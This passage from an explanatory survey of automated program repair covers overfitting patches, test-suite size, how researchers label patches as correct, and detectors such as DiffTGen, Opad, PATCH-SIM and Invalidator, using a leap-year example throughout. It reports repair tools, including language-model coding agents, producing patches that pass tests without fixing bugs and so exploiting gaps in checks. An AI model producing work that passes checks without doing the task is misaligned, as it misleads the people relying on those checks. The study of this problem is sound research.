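The totals are close to the 73% to 81% that *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) later reported for the study. They are not comparable with the 75% from Smith and colleagues, which is the share of held-out tests that a typical patch passed. Here, even a patch that passes 90% of the held-out tests counts as overfitting.

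Standard Angelix looks for an expression similar to the one it replaces, while the two alternative solvers ignore the original code. Le and colleagues suggest this is one reason the alternatives did worse.

They also trace how one wrong patch arose. Angelix was repairing another student's median program with a quarter of the instructor's tests. It inferred from the input (6, 2, 8) only that two conditions in the program had to be false. Its patch met this requirement but gave the wrong answer for (8, 2, 6). When the researchers supplied half of the tests, including (8, 2, 6), Angelix inferred that one of the conditions had to be true for that input, and its new patch passed every held-out test.

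Using the generated test suite instead of the instructor's raised the share of patches that overfitted from about 80% to 95% for the two alternative solvers, but left it about the same for Angelix. A test suite that works well for one repair tool may therefore work badly for another.

### What larger test suites buy and cost

For a fixed set of patches, adding tests can only reduce the number that pass. If the new tests are right, every patch they remove is wrong, so q falls and the odds improve. But Wu and colleagues point out that if the search is run again with the larger suite, the tool may try other patches or run out of time before it reaches a correct one.

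Larger test suites did not always help as they had in Smith and colleagues' experiment. When Le and colleagues ran Angelix with a quarter of the instructor's tests, 72 of 86 patches overfitted, compared with 60 of 74 with half the tests and 52 of 66 with three quarters. Each time, 14 patches passed every held-out test, so the extra tests reduced the number of wrong patches without adding good ones. In a separate experiment with the full suite, 20 of 81 patches were good.

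Angelix normally derives its constraints from two tests and adds others only when a patch fails them. Le and colleagues also ran it with all the tests from the start. On the student programs, the overfitting rate fell from 75% to 70%, but the number of good patches fell from 20 to 14. On the contest programs, which had only three repair tests on average, Angelix produced 126 patches instead of 81, but only 24 were good, down from 37.

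The best evidence for larger programs comes from *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, in which Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four search-based tools on 357 bugs from five Java projects. Fewer than half of each tool's patches passed an independent test suite, and the worst tool's pass rate was 14%. Larger repair suites led to better patches, but the effect was extremely small. Suites that covered more of the code were associated with slightly worse patches, which the researchers had not expected.

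Test generators can get around the oracle problem by recording the buggy program's current output as the expected output, on the assumption that most of its behavior is right. For the February function, this would produce a test that expects 29 days in 2100. The correct patch would fail that test while Patch A, the special case for 1900, would pass it, so adding a test can reduce c to zero.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) used 224 Java bugs to evaluate two ways of using generated tests. The tests often changed which patch a tool produced but were not effective at making wrong patches correct. Wu and colleagues describe similar results for UnsatGuided, a method that adds generated tests before Nopol searches for a patch. UnsatGuided reduced the damage to working behavior in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Where the original patch fixed only part of the bug, it improved the patch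 in two cases and worsened it in two.

Some generated tests need no expected output, because a crash or memory error is nearly always a fault. Wu and colleagues report that Opad, a checker that uses such tests, rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. But when Opad's developers built it into SPR, SPR correctly fixed only one more bug.

Zemín, Godio and colleagues judged patches more strictly in *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*. They ran GenProg, Angelix, Nopol and a tool called AutoFix on the student programs, then wrote a contract for each program, which is a formal statement of what must be true before and after the code runs. Another tool, Pex, searched for inputs on which a patched program broke its contract, and the researchers confirmed each failure by running the patched program. Pex found faults in some patches that had passed held-out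 tests, so earlier studies had underestimated how often constraint-based tools overfit.

Zemín and colleagues also enlarged the instructor's suites to about 100 and about 1,000 tests, with tests meant to cover nearly every input within a small range. Overfitting fell, but the tools produced few new correct fixes, and some produced fewer correct fixes than before. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to limited computing resources, since running more tests leaves less time to try other patches.

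A stronger test suite doesn't always slow the search. Long and Rinard note that a tool must run the whole suite on any wrong patch that passes, but stronger tests may let it reject the same patch after one failure. Constraint-based tools benefit less from early failures because each test they use to derive constraints gives the solver a larger problem.

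## Who decides that a patch is correct

Researchers have to label each patch as correct or incorrect before they can count overfitting patches or measure how well a detector finds them. They compare the patch with the developers' fix, run more tests on it, or ask people to judge it. All of these methods mislabel some patches, and a study's results can depend on which one it used.

### Comparison with the reference patch

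Most repair benchmarks consist of bugs that a project's developers have already fixed, and the developers' fix serves as the reference patch. The simplest rule is to call a patch correct only if its code matches the reference, but this rejects correct patches that are written differently.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, collected 177 patches for Java bugs that the repair tools' own developers had labeled correct. Of these, 45 differed in syntax from the reference patch: 33 made a different change in the same place, 2 made the same change in a different place, and 10 differed in both. The Closure compiler's developers fixed one bug by deleting an `if` statement. The repair tool SimFix kept the statement but gave it a condition that can never be true at that point, which has the same effect.

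Equivalence is easy to misjudge, though. To fix another bug, in a method that adds two complex numbers, the developers inserted a check for "not a number" just after an existing check for a missing argument, and a repair tool inserted it just before. Wang and colleagues write that the order doesn't matter, which is true for ordinary inputs. But if the first number is "not a number" and the second is missing, the developers' version raises an error and the tool's version returns "not a number".

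Researchers usually label patches by reading them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), for example, two authors inspected every plausible patch and called it correct if it was semantically equivalent to the reference patch, meaning it behaves the same way. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so the label depends on the reader's judgment, and the reader has often built the tool under test. This standard also rejects any valid fix that behaves differently from the developers' fix. We can't estimate how common such fixes are from the 45 patches, because Wang and colleagues' collection includes a patch only if people had judged it equivalent to the reference.

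### Outside developers

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) compared researchers' labels with the judgments of 35 professional developers who had no stake in the tools. Five developers judged each of 189 patches from eight repair tools. They saw the patch, the reference patch, the source files and the failing tests, and could answer that the two patches were semantically equivalent, that they were not, or "I don't know".

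All five developers agreed on 118 of the patches, calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct. A majority agreed on 187, calling 152 incorrect and 35 correct.

On the 118 unanimous patches, the researchers' labels matched the developers' 105 times, or 89%. That figure is flattering, because most of the patches were wrong, and two people who call nearly everything wrong will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

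kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The developers called 95 of the 118 patches incorrect and 23 correct, while the researchers called 82 incorrect and 29 correct and left 7 undecided. If both groups had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have matched about 61% of the time. They actually matched 89% of the time, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.72. Kappa between pairs of developers averaged 0.69. Both values count as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, where that range runs from 0.61 to 0.80.

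However, most of the disagreements were over patches that the researchers had called correct. The developers reached a majority on 43 of these patches, and the majority rejected 10. It accepted only 2 of the 135 patches that the researchers had called incorrect. Errors in labeling patches as correct matter most, because papers on repair tools highlight the number of correct patches. The researchers may have been too generous, or the developers may have been too strict.

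The developers made mistakes too. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look at the patch again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five switched to the majority's answer. Collecting five judgments per patch guards against such mistakes, but labeling 189 patches took 35 professionals up to an hour each. Wu and colleagues add that outside developers don't know a project's unwritten requirements, so they can compare a patch with the reference but can't easily tell whether a difference matters.

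### Independent tests

Running extra tests takes less human effort than having people judge each patch. Le and colleagues ran two test generators that take their expected outputs from the program with the developers' fix. DiffTGen looks for inputs on which the generated patch and the developers' fix give different outputs, and Randoop generates random sequences of method calls. Of the 152 patches that most developers had judged incorrect, DiffTGen caught 27 and Randoop caught 31. Together they caught 51, so a study that relied on these tests alone would have counted the other 101 as correct.

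The tests did catch some patches that researchers had missed, including three they had left undecided and one they had called correct. Later random testing found more such errors in published labels. Le and colleagues recommend running generated tests first to remove clear failures, then having people judge the rest. Even a failure should be interpreted with care, because it shows only that the patch behaves differently from the reference.

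### Agreeing on the requirements first

Developers agree less when they have to decide for themselves what a fix must do. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers 52 patches for five bugs at Google. Every patch made the failing test pass. Three of the authors read the bug reports and reference patches, each wrote their own list of requirements for a valid fix, and they then judged the patches independently. Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people, was only 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of the bug, about whether to allow unnecessary changes, and about requirements unrelated to the program's output, and they sometimes misread the code.

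Much of the disagreement came from differences between the lists. When the same person judged the patches again using a colleague's list, kappa between that person's two sets of verdicts was between 0.35 and 0.49. The three authors then discussed their differences and wrote one list per bug. Three new people used these lists to judge the same 52 patches, and kappa rose to 0.66. With only five bugs, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Sharing a list also doesn't ensure that its requirements are right.

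Shi and colleagues next tested whether a language model could judge patches. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of requirements for each of 50 bugs from the bug description and the reference patch. Engineers revised 44 of the drafts, mostly by deleting requirements that a correct fix didn't need to meet. In ten drafts, they loosened requirements that were too closely based on the reference patch. The model then used the finished lists to judge 115 patches for 48 of the bugs. Three of the authors also judged each patch with the same lists and settled disagreements by discussion.

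In the table, precision is the share of model-accepted patches that people had judged valid, and recall is the share of valid patches that the model accepted.

| Patches | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 on which all three people agreed at first | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| All 115 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

On the full set, the model accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches and 22 of the 71 invalid ones, so its rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. People had also disagreed at first about 14 of those 22 invalid patches. Kappa on the full set fell to 0.38 when the judge had the unedited lists, and was 0.39 when it had only the reference patch. Much of the judge's performance therefore depended on the engineers' edits.

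"Valid" is also a stricter standard than "correct". One sample list requires the fix to initialize a variable in a particular file using a particular language feature. The model rejected 219 of the 504 patches that passed the previously failing test. About 61% of those rejections were for violating listed requirements, which often concerned style or design, so 219 is not a count of overfitting patches.

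### The project's maintainers

A project's maintainers are the people most likely to know its unwritten requirements, but they decide whether to merge a patch, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether it is correct.

In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 patches written by language models. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the merged fixes. They couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and the issues were old, so ordinary reviews may be more consistent. Their reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality as well as failure to fix the bug.

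Knowing that a language model wrote a patch can also affect whether reviewers accept it. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the same automated checks. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at proposed changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Maintainers closed most of them without comment, and closed some only because they looked AI-generated. A researcher who treated every closed proposal as an incorrect patch would therefore mislabel some of them.

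Merged patches can be wrong too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. Eighteen met the study's criterion for a speedup, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

### Bugs with no settled answer

Sometimes nobody has decided what the program should do. Patch D for the February function returns 28 for the year 1500, as the Gregorian rule requires. But the Gregorian calendar began in 1582, and February 1500 had 29 days under the Julian calendar used at the time. If the function's documentation doesn't mention early years, neither 28 nor 29 is clearly wrong. A reviewer who used Patch D as the reference would still reject a patch that returned 29.

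*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) shows how much the definition of a correct patch can matter. Nafis and a second annotator labeled 104 patches, counting a patch as correct only if it behaves like the developers' fix on every input that can reach the code. They agreed on all 104, which shows that they applied the rule consistently. But they rejected 13 of the 30 patches that earlier reviewers had accepted. Several of the 13 differed from the developers' fix only in the wording of an error message or the order of some arithmetic, and many users would consider those correct.

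Wu and colleagues recommend publishing disputed cases with the reasons for the dispute instead of forcing each into "correct" or "incorrect". They cite an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues from Python projects, in which 51 of 77 suspicious patches were left as uncertain. Some labeling methods also allow for doubt. *Historian* (Moslemi, Lami and Koyuncu, 2026) compares new patches with ones people have already checked, and labels a patch "unknown" if the earlier cases don't settle it.

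### Comparing tools when some labels are missing

Researchers often count unlabeled patches as incorrect, which can change which tool appears to win. Nafis instead calculates every result that the missing labels allow. Suppose methods A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

| Bug | A's choice | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | matches the developers' fix | failed a test |
| 2 | same patch as B | same patch as A |
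| 3 | patch a, passed the tests but unreviewed | failed a test |
| 4 | failed a test | patch b, passed the tests but unreviewed |

Let a and b equal 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it isn't. Bug 2 can't separate the methods, so A's success rate minus B's is

(1 + a − b) / 4

This ranges from 0 to 50 percentage points. Nafis calls a comparison "decided" if the range excludes zero and "open" if it doesn't, so this one is open. If a new test shows that b is wrong, the range becomes 25 to 50 points and A wins. If it shows that a is wrong, the comparison stays open.

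Testing can never decide some comparisons. Without bug 1, the difference is (a − b) / 3. Tests can only rule patches out, so they can at most reduce both a and b to 0, which is a tie. To decide the comparison, someone would have to show that one of the patches is correct.

Nafis applied the method to 55,466 patches that various language models had produced for 488 Java bugs. The patches came from the published archive of RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair. Nafis compared a learned method for choosing the best patch with 16 alternatives. Only 3.9% of the patches had no label, but they left 4 of the 16 comparisons undecided, including those with the closest competitors. Counting unlabeled patches as incorrect would have given the learned method three more wins and a tie. One of those wins would have been by 3.1 points, although the real difference could have been anywhere from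 −1.6 to +4.3.

More tests and human review settled three of the four. Testing could never settle the last one, a comparison, and 34.7 hours of computing time on tests had left it open. Rerunning copies of the developers' fix settled it in less than an hour.

Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should pass the tests, but the archive recorded 10.7% of these copies as failing. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, it recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Nafis reran 80 of the copies recorded as failing; 71 gave a clear result, and 68 of those passed. The archive had therefore undercounted GPT-4's correct patches far more than RepairLLaMA's, although correcting for this didn't reverse any comparison in RepairLLaMA's original paper.

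A decided comparison still depends on the known labels being right. Two to nine wrong labels would reopen each of the four comparisons that were decided late, while reopening any of the other twelve would take at least 29. The result also applies only to the bugs studied. The learned method beat all 16 alternatives on this archive, but on two other benchmarks it did worse than choosing the patch that the models generated most often.

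Nafis also reexamined a benchmark that scores five overfitting detectors on 169 patches. Its creators had labeled 79 of the patches as overfitting without reviewing them. If those labels are treated as unknown, either detector in each of the ten possible pairs could be the better one. The largest reported gap, about 10 points, could be anywhere from 42 points in the same direction to 11 points in the opposite direction.

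## Detecting wrong patches by running them

If a patch is wrong, some relevant input makes the patched program misbehave. A detector can search for such an input by running the program, but it also needs an oracle to tell a wrong output from a right one. Researchers who grade repair tools can use the developers' fix as the oracle. Detectors built for bugs that are still open have no such fix, so they rely on weaker signs, such as a crash or an unexpected change in a test that used to pass.

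### Random inputs

The February function shows how well random inputs work with a perfect oracle. Suppose the relevant years are 1600 to 2100, which makes 501. A tester draws 100 of them at random, with repeats allowed, and checks each output against the calendar. If a patch is wrong for k of the 501 years, the chance that at least one draw exposes it is

1 − (1 − k/501)^100

| Patch | Years it gets wrong | Chance that 100 draws expose it | Years on which it differs from the unpatched function |
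|---|---|---|---|
| A (special case for 1900) | 3 | 45% | 1 |
| B (no century year is a leap year) | 2 | 33% | 6 |
| C (always 28) | 122 | almost 100% | 126 |
| D (correct) | 0 | 0% | 4 |

The tester has about one chance in a trillion of missing Patch C. Catching Patch B 95% of the time would take about 750 draws, so trying all 501 years once would take fewer runs. Most programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all.

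Deleting a feature tends to change every output that depends on it, so almost any input that reaches the feature will expose the deletion. GenProg's deletions went undetected because few tests reached the deleted code or checked what it produced. A patch with a narrow error is much harder to catch, even with a perfect oracle, because the tester has to find one of the few inputs that trigger the error, either by luck or by searching in the right place.

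### Aiming at the edited code

*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) describes DiffTGen, a tool that searches for inputs on which a patch changes the program's behavior. It takes the buggy program, the patched program, a list of the edited statements and an oracle, and works in three stages.

1. It inserts a dummy statement into a copy of the patched program, placed so that it runs only when the edit makes a difference to the path through the code. If a patch changes `x < 999` to `x < 1000`, for example, the dummy statement runs only when x is 999.
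2. A test generator called EvoSuite evolves inputs that reach the dummy statement. DiffTGen runs the buggy and patched programs on each input and compares the results.
3. Where the results differ, the oracle decides which of them, if either, is right. If the patched program is wrong, DiffTGen writes a test that rejects the patch.

For Patch B, the dummy statement would run only for the six century years from 1600 to 2100, so the search would have to cover six years instead of 501. The patch is wrong for two of those six. This approach can't expose Patch A, though. Patch A differs from the unpatched function only in 1900, which it gets right. Both versions give the same wrong answer in 1700, 1800 and 2100, and DiffTGen doesn't look for inputs where the two versions agree.

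One of the real bugs was in a Java function that converts text such as "yes" or "true" to a true-or-false value. It crashed on "tru" because a missing `return` let the code for three-letter words run on into the code for four-letter words. Nopol's patch changed a condition so that the function ignored the first letter of a three-letter word. The function no longer crashed on "tru", and the tests passed. DiffTGen took about four minutes to find that the patched function treated "@es" as "yes".

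Xin and Reiss ran DiffTGen on 89 patches from four Java repair tools, using the developers' fixes as the oracle. They judged 10 patches obviously correct and treated the other 79 as suspect. DiffTGen exposed 39 of the 79, or 49%, and took about seven minutes per patch. Some of the suspect patches may have been correct, so its true detection rate could be higher. At least 34 of the 39 broke something that had worked before.

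DiffTGen did not flag the other 50 patches, which include the 10 correct ones. For 17, EvoSuite produced no input that reached the edit. For another 11, it reached the edit, but the two programs behaved alike. DiffTGen found a difference for the remaining 22, but five of those patches were correct, and for the others it couldn't use the difference, for example because a value depended on the clock. Chance also affected the search. Thirty one-minute runs of EvoSuite exposed 39 patches, while a single 30-minute run exposed 27.

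Xin and Reiss then added the new tests to the original suites and ran the repair tools again on the 39 bugs. For 36 of them, the tools ended up with no patch. One tool found four correct patches for one bug, plus two that Xin and Reiss believe are wrong but DiffTGen did not expose. Only 4 of the 39 bugs had a correct patch in the tool's search space, so better tests could not have helped much more. Qi and colleagues had seen the same thing when they reran GenProg.

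### Recording what the developers' fix does

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* evaluates a simpler method, random testing with ground truth. The test generators EvoSuite and Randoop create tests from the program with the developers' fix and record its outputs and exceptions as the expected results. The researchers run each test three times on that program and discard any that fail. They run the remaining tests on each patch and label the patch overfitting if any test fails. The tests can include inputs on which the patch didn't change the program's behavior, so this method can catch incomplete fixes like Patch A.

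The researchers collected 638 patches from 14 repair tools and generated about 4.5 million tests. Earlier studies had labeled 381 of the patches overfitting, and the tests caught 274 of them, or 72%. DiffTGen caught 143 of the same 381, partly because it needs comparable values from both programs and so can miss a patch that makes the program crash. The generated tests also record whether the program should raise an exception.

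A bug in a Java text library shows why that matters. One repair tool produced three patches for it, and the tool's developers labeled all three correct. Each patch inserted the right statement, but in a different place. One matched the library developers' fix. The other two put the statement one or two lines too early, which made the program run out of memory on some inputs.

The method caught only 9 of 37 overfitting patches for the Closure compiler. A compiler needs elaborate inputs that are hard to generate randomly, and many of Closure's methods can't be called directly from a test. Generating the tests for 117 bugs also took about 246 hours of computing time. But researchers can reuse such tests, and those from earlier studies caught 219 of the 381 patches.

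The other 257 patches had been labeled correct. Of these, 160 had the same code as the developers' fix, and all of them passed. Among the remaining 97, the tests rejected 16. The people who had labeled the patches agreed that 10 of those 16 labels were mistakes. The other six were false alarms:

- One test set a numerical tolerance to a negative number. The program was never meant to receive one, but nothing in the code told the test generator so.
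- Two patches raised the right exception from a different function.
- One patch used an equivalent formula and got a result that differed only in the last digit, because the developers' fix looked the value up in a table.
- Two patches behaved differently on invalid inputs, where the developers' fix was itself imperfect. One of them was arguably better than the fix, because it reported an invalid number that the fix silently ignored.

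The study reports a false-alarm rate of 6 in 257, or 2.3%. That rate makes the tests look more reliable than they are, because the 160 patches identical to the developers' had almost no chance of failing. The tests rejected 6 of the 87 patches that were correct but written differently, or about 7%. This figure is more useful for grading a tool that doesn't simply reproduce the developers' code.

Wu and colleagues recommend further inspection when a patch behaves differently from the reference, unless the input is valid and the requirements determine the correct output. For this reason, manual inspection follows the automated comparison in PatchDiff, a newer tool.

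### Comparing invariants instead of outputs

*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) also uses the developers' fix, but it doesn't generate new inputs. It runs the existing tests on the buggy program, the developers' version and the patched version. For each version, a program called Daikon infers likely invariants, which are properties that held in the runs it observed, such as "x is never negative". Invalidator treats an invariant as part of the intended behavior if it holds in both the buggy program and the developers' version, and as part of the bug if it holds in the buggy program but not in the developers' version. It labels a patch as overfitting if the patch breaks an invariant of the first kind or keeps one of the second.

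Le-Cong and colleagues describe an optimization routine that never stopped on some inputs. A patch from the deletion tool Kali made it return after one pass through its loop. In the buggy program and the developers' version, Daikon inferred that each call increases the iteration count. In Kali's version, Daikon inferred that each call increases the count by exactly one. Invalidator treats this second property as evidence that the patch is wrong because it didn't hold in the other two versions, even though it doesn't contradict the first property.

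On a set of 508 overfitting and 377 correct patches, the invariants alone caught 51% of the overfitting ones, and 97% of the patches they flagged were overfitting. Invalidator then uses a trained model to classify the remaining patches from their code, which raised the share caught to 79% with the same precision.

The invariants come from the existing tests, so they can expose a wrong patch only if it causes unusual behavior while those tests run. Kali's patch cut a loop short, which was visible in the iteration count. Patches A, B and D return the same three values on the February tests, so any invariants that relate the year to the result would be the same for all three patches.

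### Crashes and memory errors

Without the developers' fix, a detector can still look for behavior that is wrong in any program. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) presents Opad, which does this for C programs. Opad uses a fuzzer, a program that randomly changes valid inputs, to generate up to 31,904 new inputs per bug from those in existing tests. It runs the buggy and patched programs on the new inputs and checks for crashes. It also uses a tool called Valgrind to detect memory errors, such as reading a variable that has no value yet.

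Opad rejects a patch if the patched program does worse than the buggy one on any test, for instance by crashing where the buggy program didn't. It doesn't reject a patch for every crash, because large programs contain other bugs that a correct patch doesn't fix. Yang and colleagues found that if Opad had also counted tests on which both versions fail, it would have rejected correct patches for 53% of the bugs.

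Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, but 248 of those it rejected were for a single bug in libtiff. It also rejected the correct patch for that bug, so those 248 rejections are poor evidence that it can distinguish correct patches from overfitting ones. On the other bugs, it rejected 73 of 179 overfitting patches, or 41%.

The correct libtiff patch failed because it exposed a second bug. The buggy program stopped before it reached an outdated check. Once the patch let the program continue, the check made it crash. Yang and colleagues reported the problem and libtiff's developers fixed it, so the rejection was useful even though the patch was correct. Opad rejected correct patches for two PHP bugs for similar reasons.

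Those rejections matter when Opad guides a repair tool. SPR correctly fixed 11 bugs on its own and 12 with only the crash check on fuzzed inputs. The extra fix was for another libtiff bug, where 13 wrong patches came before the correct one in SPR's order. Those wrong patches disabled a routine that cleans up malformed images, so the fuzzed images crashed the program. When Yang and colleagues also switched on the memory checks, SPR lost the two PHP fixes, and its total fell to 10.

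Crash and memory checks are also of little use against wrong patches that don't crash, including all the wrong February patches. For 9 of the 45 bugs that Yang and colleagues studied, some fuzzed inputs made the buggy and correctly fixed programs behave differently, so a better oracle could have rejected more patches. The checks are even weaker in Java, which prevents most memory errors by design. When Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad to Java and gave it up to 20 tests per patch, it rejected none of 110 wrong patches. With up to 50 tests, it rejected three.

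### Comparing runs before and after the patch

Xiong and colleagues' detector, PATCH-SIM, relies on two assumptions. The first is that a correct patch changes little about how a passing test runs but much more about how a failing test runs. The second is that tests that run similarly probably have the same result, which PATCH-SIM uses to predict whether a newly generated input is a passing or failing test.

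PATCH-SIM records a run as the sequence of statements that the program executes. To compare two runs a and b, it finds their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest sequence left in both after deleting items from each. The distance between the runs is

distance(a, b) = 1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|)

Identical runs have a distance of 0, and runs with no statement in common have a distance of 1. The method has three steps.

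1. Randoop generates inputs for three minutes, and PATCH-SIM keeps up to 20 that reach the patched method.
2. PATCH-SIM runs each new input on the buggy program and finds the existing test with the most similar run. If that test passes, the new input counts as passing, and if it fails, the new input counts as failing. PATCH-SIM discards an input that is equally close to both kinds.
3. It runs every test before and after the patch and measures how far each run moved. It rejects the patch if any passing test moved by 0.25 or more, or if some passing test moved at least as far as the failing tests did on average.

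This catches the charting patch that returned before drawing anything. A passing test that had run the whole drawing routine stopped at the routine's first line after the patch, which is a large change.

PATCH-SIM would miss Patch B. If the patch edits the condition in the February function, the runs for 2023 and 2024 don't change. The run for 1900 changes from "check the condition, return 29" to "check the condition, return 28", a distance of 0.5. Patch D produces the same distances, so PATCH-SIM keeps both. The year 2000 would distinguish the two patches, but in the unpatched function its run is identical to the run for 2024, which passes, and to the run for 1900, which fails. PATCH-SIM therefore discards the only kind of input that could expose Patch B.

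In the first evaluation, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches (56%) and kept all 29 correct ones. It rejected 54 even without any generated tests, so most of the benefit came from watching the existing tests more closely. Filtering raised the share of correct patches from 21% to 38%, so most of the patches that PATCH-SIM accepted were still wrong.

Many of the 48 misses came from a lack of suitable tests. In 21 cases, only one failing test reached the patched method, which left PATCH-SIM with few or no passing tests to compare. In 27 cases, including some of those 21, Randoop failed to reach the method or trigger the wrong behavior.

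The perfect record on correct patches may be partly luck. Xiong and colleagues also tried PATCH-SIM on 194 fixes by developers, and it rejected 16 of them, or 8%. A detector with an 8% error rate would still keep all 29 correct patches about one time in twelve. But developers' fixes tend to be more complex than patches from the tools of that time, so the error rate on those tools' patches may have been lower. In 10 of the 16 rejections, the passing tests behaved much as before, but the fix did the same work with different statements, for example by calling another method. Other researchers have since retested PATCH-SIM on larger sets of patches.

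### Tests that record the bug

The buggy program can also be used as an oracle, but tests that record its output can record the bug too. A test generated for February 2000 correctly expects 29 and rules out Patch B. The test for 2100 described earlier also expects 29, which is wrong, so it rules out Patch D and lets Patch A pass.

MinImpact, one of the two methods in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, is for tools that can list several plausible patches. It picks the patch that fails the fewest generated tests, on the theory that a good patch changes little. The last column of the February table implies that, with one generated test for each year from 1600 to 2100, Patch A would fail one test, Patch D four and Patch B six. MinImpact would choose Patch A, which changes less of the program's behavior because it fixes less of the bug.

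*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) presents UnsatGuided, a method for constraint-based repair tools such as Nopol. It tries to filter out generated tests that record the bug as correct behavior. UnsatGuided first gets a patch using only the developers' tests, then generates tests for the files the patch changed and adds them one at a time. After each addition, it runs the repair tool again, allowing up to twice the time the first patch took. It keeps the new test if the tool finds a patch and otherwise drops it, on the assumption that the test contradicts the developers' tests or slows the search too much.

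UnsatGuided would drop a generated test that expects 29 for the year 1900, because it contradicts the reproduction test. A test that expects 29 for 2100 doesn't contradict any test in the suite, so UnsatGuided keeps it if the repair tool can write a condition that singles out 1900. The tool then can't produce the correct patch, because that patch would fail the 2100 test.

A bad test is therefore less likely to cause a contradiction, and UnsatGuided is less likely to drop it, when the repair tool can write more kinds of conditions. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a function gives wrong answers for 5, 6 and 7, and the tool can write only ranges, such as "x is between 0 and 10". The developers' tests require 1 and 7 to fall inside the range, so 5 must too. If a generated test records the wrong answer for 5, no range can pass every test, and UnsatGuided drops the generated one. If the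 tool could also write "x is not 5", it could satisfy the bad test, and UnsatGuided would keep it.

This explains why UnsatGuided, as described earlier, reduced the damage to working behavior in most cases but did little for incomplete fixes. Tests taken from the buggy program are reliable where the program already works, but elsewhere they are reliable only if the developers' tests happen to expose the mistake.

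### Contracts and proofs

A formal specification is a stronger oracle than any of these, because it defines the right output for every input. For the February function, a contract might require that for any year after 1582 the result is 29 if the year is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100, and 28 otherwise. Software can then check the output for any year without someone looking up the answer. A search for inputs that violate the contract, like the one Zemín and colleagues ran, can still miss an error that affects only a few inputs.

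A proof removes that risk by showing that no such input exists. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, could accept a proof that Patch D meets the February contract. Nobody could write a valid proof for Patches A, B or C, however rarely they go wrong. If a repair tool had to supply a proof with each patch, it could not pass by exploiting gaps between tests.

Proofs have taken too much work to be practical for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models are now reducing the work required.

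A proof may cover only one property, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a set size. Such a proof would have ruled out the security hole that GenProg reopened in libtiff, if it covered the relevant code and image sizes, but it would not show that libtiff decodes images correctly. Similarly, a proof that the February function always returns 28 or 29 would hold for all four patches and for the unpatched function.

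The specification can also be wrong. Suppose whoever writes the February contract forgets the rule about years divisible by 400. The contract then describes Patch B exactly, so a proof checker would accept it, and no valid proof would exist for Patch D. A contract can also cover too little. If it applies only to years from 2001 to 2099, the unpatched function already satisfies it.

The risk is greater when the same language model writes both the patch and the specification. Wu and colleagues point out that a generated test can rest on the same misreading of a bug report as the patch. So can a generated contract. People can check a contract against examples with known answers, but for the contract with the missing rule, this would reveal the error only if the examples included a year such as 2000.

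## Judging a patch from its code

Running a patched program can be slow. PATCH-SIM, which compares runs before and after a patch, took about 30 minutes per patch in one experiment. Other detectors read only the code, so they can screen patches in seconds. They rely on wrong patches often resembling one another, as GenProg's deletions did.

### Rules against suspicious edits

Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for the GenProg benchmark. They looked for edits that were common in the wrong patches and rare in the correct ones, and turned them into seven rules called anti-patterns. A repair tool that follows the rules may not:

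- delete a `return`, an exit, an assertion or a call to an error function
- delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop
- delete the only statement in a block
- delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` checks
- delete the statement that updates a loop's counter
- insert a `return` or `goto` anywhere except at the end of a block
- insert a condition that is always true or always false.

These edits are easy ways to pass weak tests. For instance, an inserted `return` can give the expected answer for the failing test while leaving the bug in place for every other input.

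Patch A for the February function does that if it is written as a new first line. It can also be written as a change to the existing condition, and the rules apply differently to the two forms.

| Patch | As a new first line | As a new condition for the `if` |
|---|---|---|
| A | `if year == 1900: return 28` (blocked) | `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` (allowed) |
| B | `if year % 100 == 0: return 28` (blocked) | `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` (allowed) |
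| C | `return 28` (blocked) | `False` (blocked) |
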